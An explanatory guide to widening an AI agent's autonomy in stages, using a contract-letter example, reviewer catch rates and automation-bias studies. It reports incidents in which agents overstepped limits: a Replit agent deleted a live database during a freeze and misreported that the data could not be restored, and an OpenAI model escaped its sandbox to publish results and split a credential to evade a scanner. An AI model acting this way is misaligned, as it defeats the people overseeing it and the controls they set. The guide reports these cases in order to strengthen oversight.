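Few people would say outright that 60 good letters prove a model is perfect, but less obvious reasoning usually leads people to decide as if it were.

A demonstration can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model gets a difficult contract right 70% of the time, someone who tries it three times will get at least one good result in 97% of cases, and people at the sales meeting will see that one.

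An average success rate can also be mistaken for a guarantee. The 96% rate from the invented trial of 76 contracts doesn't apply equally to every letter. If the trial's rates held, all of the roughly 16 wrong letters would be among the 100 contracts with amendments. Reviewing those 100 would cost £1,500 and prevent errors worth about £26,000. The company shouldn't yet stop reviewing the other 300, because finding no errors in 30 plain contracts still leaves an upper bound of 9.5% on their error rate.

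Commercial pressure starts earlier, often before the trial. If next year's budget already counts the lawyer's time as saved, a manager will accept 60 clean letters as enough and find reasons not to pay for 300. Pressure also makes a long record of approvals poor evidence that the agent deserved them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may be tired or in a hurry rather than increasingly confident in it. Staff impressions are not reliable evidence either, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up.

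### Why reviewers catch less over time

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and it may not last. According to *Looks Fine to Me*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when it fails. A lawyer who stops working through amendments herself will gradually get worse at spotting a wrong deadline.

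Reviewers may also pay less attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked complacency to attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. According to the summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), people pay less attention to whatever a machine already handles. This makes sense for people with other work to do, and it is harmless until the machine makes a mistake.

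Both works are older than language models, but recent experiments show similar lapses with AI output. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the supplied checks had missed in the coding agent's programs. In 65 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but often they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill, and only a test that included a refund, or a close reading of the code, would have exposed the error. In five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

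Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the company should choose a reviewer who knows contracts over one who knows the software.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

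A much larger experiment found lower catch rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. The researchers replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

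The next table puts these catch rates into the calculation for step four, with the same £15 review and £2,000 error.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Failure rate above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, as assumed | 80% | 0.94% |
| Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* | 39% | 1.9% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 4.4% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 requests | 5% | 15% |

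If the model fails 4.9% of the time and the reviewer catches 5% of its errors, the company would pay about £108 per contract with review and £97 without it. A reviewer who caught 80% of errors would bring the cost down to £34, so the company should improve its review before giving the model more autonomy.

A lawyer reading real contracts may do much better than the testers, who had no stake in the code. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. In all four, the participants were experts doing work like their own. Three of the nine also had experts doing work like their own, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

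Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

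The effort required to check an answer also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that AI explanations don't consistently help. The company should therefore show the lawyer the relevant clause and amendments next to the deadline, and make correcting a letter as quick as approving it.

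Warning reviewers about relying too much on AI may help somewhat. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee certain systems to remain aware of this risk, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). After participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their first results, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that improvement, and participants still left about half the defects unfixed.

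The company can measure how often its own reviewer catches errors instead of assuming 80%. Over several weeks, it can mix 20 letters with known errors in with the real ones, using software to block them from being sent. If the lawyer catches 16, the best estimate is 80%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise agents outside experiments. It analysed use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and almost a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

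New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

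This reading is plausible, but the data don't show that users' monitoring works, and nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to notice. The Decoder, a news site, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

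Trust also seems to grow independently of the models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that habits and the product mattered as well as capability. Inside Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less supervision can therefore accompany better results, at least among people who know the tool very well.

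About 0.8% of actions by the other companies' agents appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still roughly 8,000 actions in the sample. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a program by running it. Anthropic notes that checking may take much more effort in fields such as law, so trust may develop more slowly there. The same habits would also be riskier in those fields, because a mistake such as a wrong deadline produces no error message.

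### Agents with too much access

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports permanent data loss, which conflicts with Fortune's account. The OECD summary is labeled as AI-generated.

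Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones and a planning-only mode for the agent. Both measures limit what the agent can access, whereas the freeze had relied on the agent to obey it. For step nine, blocking the model's access to the mailbox is a much stronger safeguard than writing "Don't send anything" in the prompt.

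The agent's steerability failed in an environment where it could do serious damage, but the case doesn't show that Lemkin overestimated its programming skill. It also doesn't show how often the agent did such things, since it is a single incident that he documented on social media. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is more generated text and doesn't establish the cause.

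OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company gave staff limited access to the model and monitored what it did. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to isolate it, then published the results.

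OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. In another case, a scanner detected a security credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later. Each action could look acceptable if checked on its own.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

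If OpenAI misjudged the model here, it underestimated what the model could do, because earlier models had given up at the same barrier. Existing tests had missed the behaviour, but monitoring during limited access revealed it before a wider release. OpenAI doesn't say how often the model broke its limits, and no outsider has confirmed that the fixes work.

Some agents had too much access but did no damage. Anthropic lists three actions by its own agents that an automatic check stopped. In one, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. These examples show that such mistakes happen even at a company that builds the models. Anthropic picked them to promote the check, so they don't show how many mistakes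 it misses.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Because the collection contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents mishandle files.

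### The case for less review

A serious argument for companies to review less is that people who approve nearly everything spend time and gain little safety. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests from appearing.

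An automatic check may do better than a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that screens each command blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic cites this result as a reason for making automatic screening the default. The company, which sells the product and ran the study, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

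Some failures also appear only in use. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and its long-running model is a good example. A company that waits for proof before giving a model any real work may never collect the evidence it needs. Feng and colleagues add that human involvement can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the person to follow.

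These arguments are strong against asking for approval of every action but weaker against review in general, because people approve some things less readily than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but 3% of individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, and notes that plans give people more information than a bare command.

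For step four, before the model writes anything, the lawyer could approve one line per contract that gives the notice period, the clauses it comes from and the deadline. The lawyer can then concentrate on the facts that can cost £20,000 if they're wrong, and a person or a program can check the rest of the letter more cheaply. It's also possible to learn from using a model without leaving it unsupervised. OpenAI discovered its model's behaviour because access was limited and someone was monitoring it.

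### Widening autonomy in stages

The company can let the evidence decide how far the model may go:

1. Start with actions that someone can undo.
2. Find the least human involvement with which the step meets its target.
3. Write down the results that will widen the model's access, and those that will narrow it.
4. Give the model only the access that the current stage needs.
5. Keep checking a sample after the regular review ends.
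6. Test again when anything important changes.

Reversible actions are the first to justify autonomy because their errors are cheap to correct. Suppose a wrong entry in the contract register costs £20 to fix, provided someone notices it before anybody relies on it. If a review costs £15 and catches 80% of errors, checking every entry would pay only if the model got 94% of them wrong. The same model can therefore be allowed to work without review at step ten but not at step nine.

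For the second item, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses the target, a person gives more help in each new round until it succeeds, first by approving or rejecting its actions, then by also giving advice, and so on. To save effort, the company can start at the level of help it expects the agent to need. They offer this as a sketch and haven't tested it. The person helping should be no more careful than reviewers normally are, or the result will be too favourable.

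The stages for step four might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the model may do | What the lawyer reads | Moves on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save drafts in a folder | Every letter | 398 plain contracts in a row show no error |
| 2 | Put letters for plain contracts, once a manager has decided to cancel, in an outbox that waits a day | One in ten plain contracts and all the others | Another full round stays within the limits |
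| 3 | Send letters for plain contracts after the manager's decision | One in ten plain contracts and all the others | The company sees no reason to go further |

Stage one requires 398 letters rather than 319 because the lawyer misses some errors. If she catches 80% of them, a clean record is weaker evidence, and the company needs about a quarter more letters to compensate. With only 300 plain contracts, the model can't leave stage one this year, but her stage-one reviews count as evidence, so the company doesn't need a separate trial.

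It should keep reading a sample at later stages because reviews also reveal when the model has got worse. Suppose the failure rate rises to 5%. A lawyer who reads every letter and catches 80% of errors will catch her first error after about 25 letters on average. If she reads one letter in ten, it will take about 250, by which time about a dozen wrong letters will have gone out.

The company should decide in advance what will move the model back a stage, because people can easily explain away an error once they depend on the time saved. For example, the model could return to full review after two errors in any block of 100 letters that the lawyer reads. If she finds every error, a model with a 0.5% failure rate will trigger this rule by bad luck in about 9% of blocks, and one with a 5% failure rate will trigger it in about 96%. A single wrong deadline or attempt to use a tool without permission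 should also move the model back.

If Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. An automatic rule like this has the advantage that no manager can postpone it.

Narrowing a model's autonomy means taking away some of its access, not just reminding it of the rules. When OpenAI paused a major training run in August 2026 over security risks, it reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them. It then assessed each piece of work separately before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company in the contract example can restore step four the same way, starting with plain contracts and leaving the amended ones with the lawyer until someone finds the cause of the errors.

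Permissions alone can't keep an agent to the task it was given. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use and still did more than anyone had asked. The company should therefore check what the model changed as well as whether it broke a technical limit.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to a model together with its instructions, tools and environment. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate and would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed. No authority issues such certificates for step four, but the company can apply the same rule to its own approvals.

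A better model is no exception, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Small changes can matter too. If the company gives the model a tool that can edit the register, earlier trials don't show how the model will use the tool.

Sometimes the supplier changes how much autonomy an agent has. In August 2026, Anthropic switched new Claude Code sessions on several plans from manual approval to automatic screening, unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. A customer's agents could therefore gain autonomy without anyone there deciding to grant it. The company should lock the model version and approval settings where the product allows it, and have someone read the supplier's notices.

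The organization can keep a set of contracts with known answers, including every contract on which an earlier model failed, so that it doesn't have to build each test from nothing. It runs the whole set after each change to the model, and the model goes back to stage one until the results are in. Restoring the model's access also requires testing it on a fresh random sample, because a new model may fail on contracts that the old one got right.

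After a major change, such as a new model, the count towards 398 letters restarts from zero. Rerunning the saved contracts is probably enough after a minor one, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions. The company should list beforehand which changes are major and which are minor, and treat any unlisted change as major.
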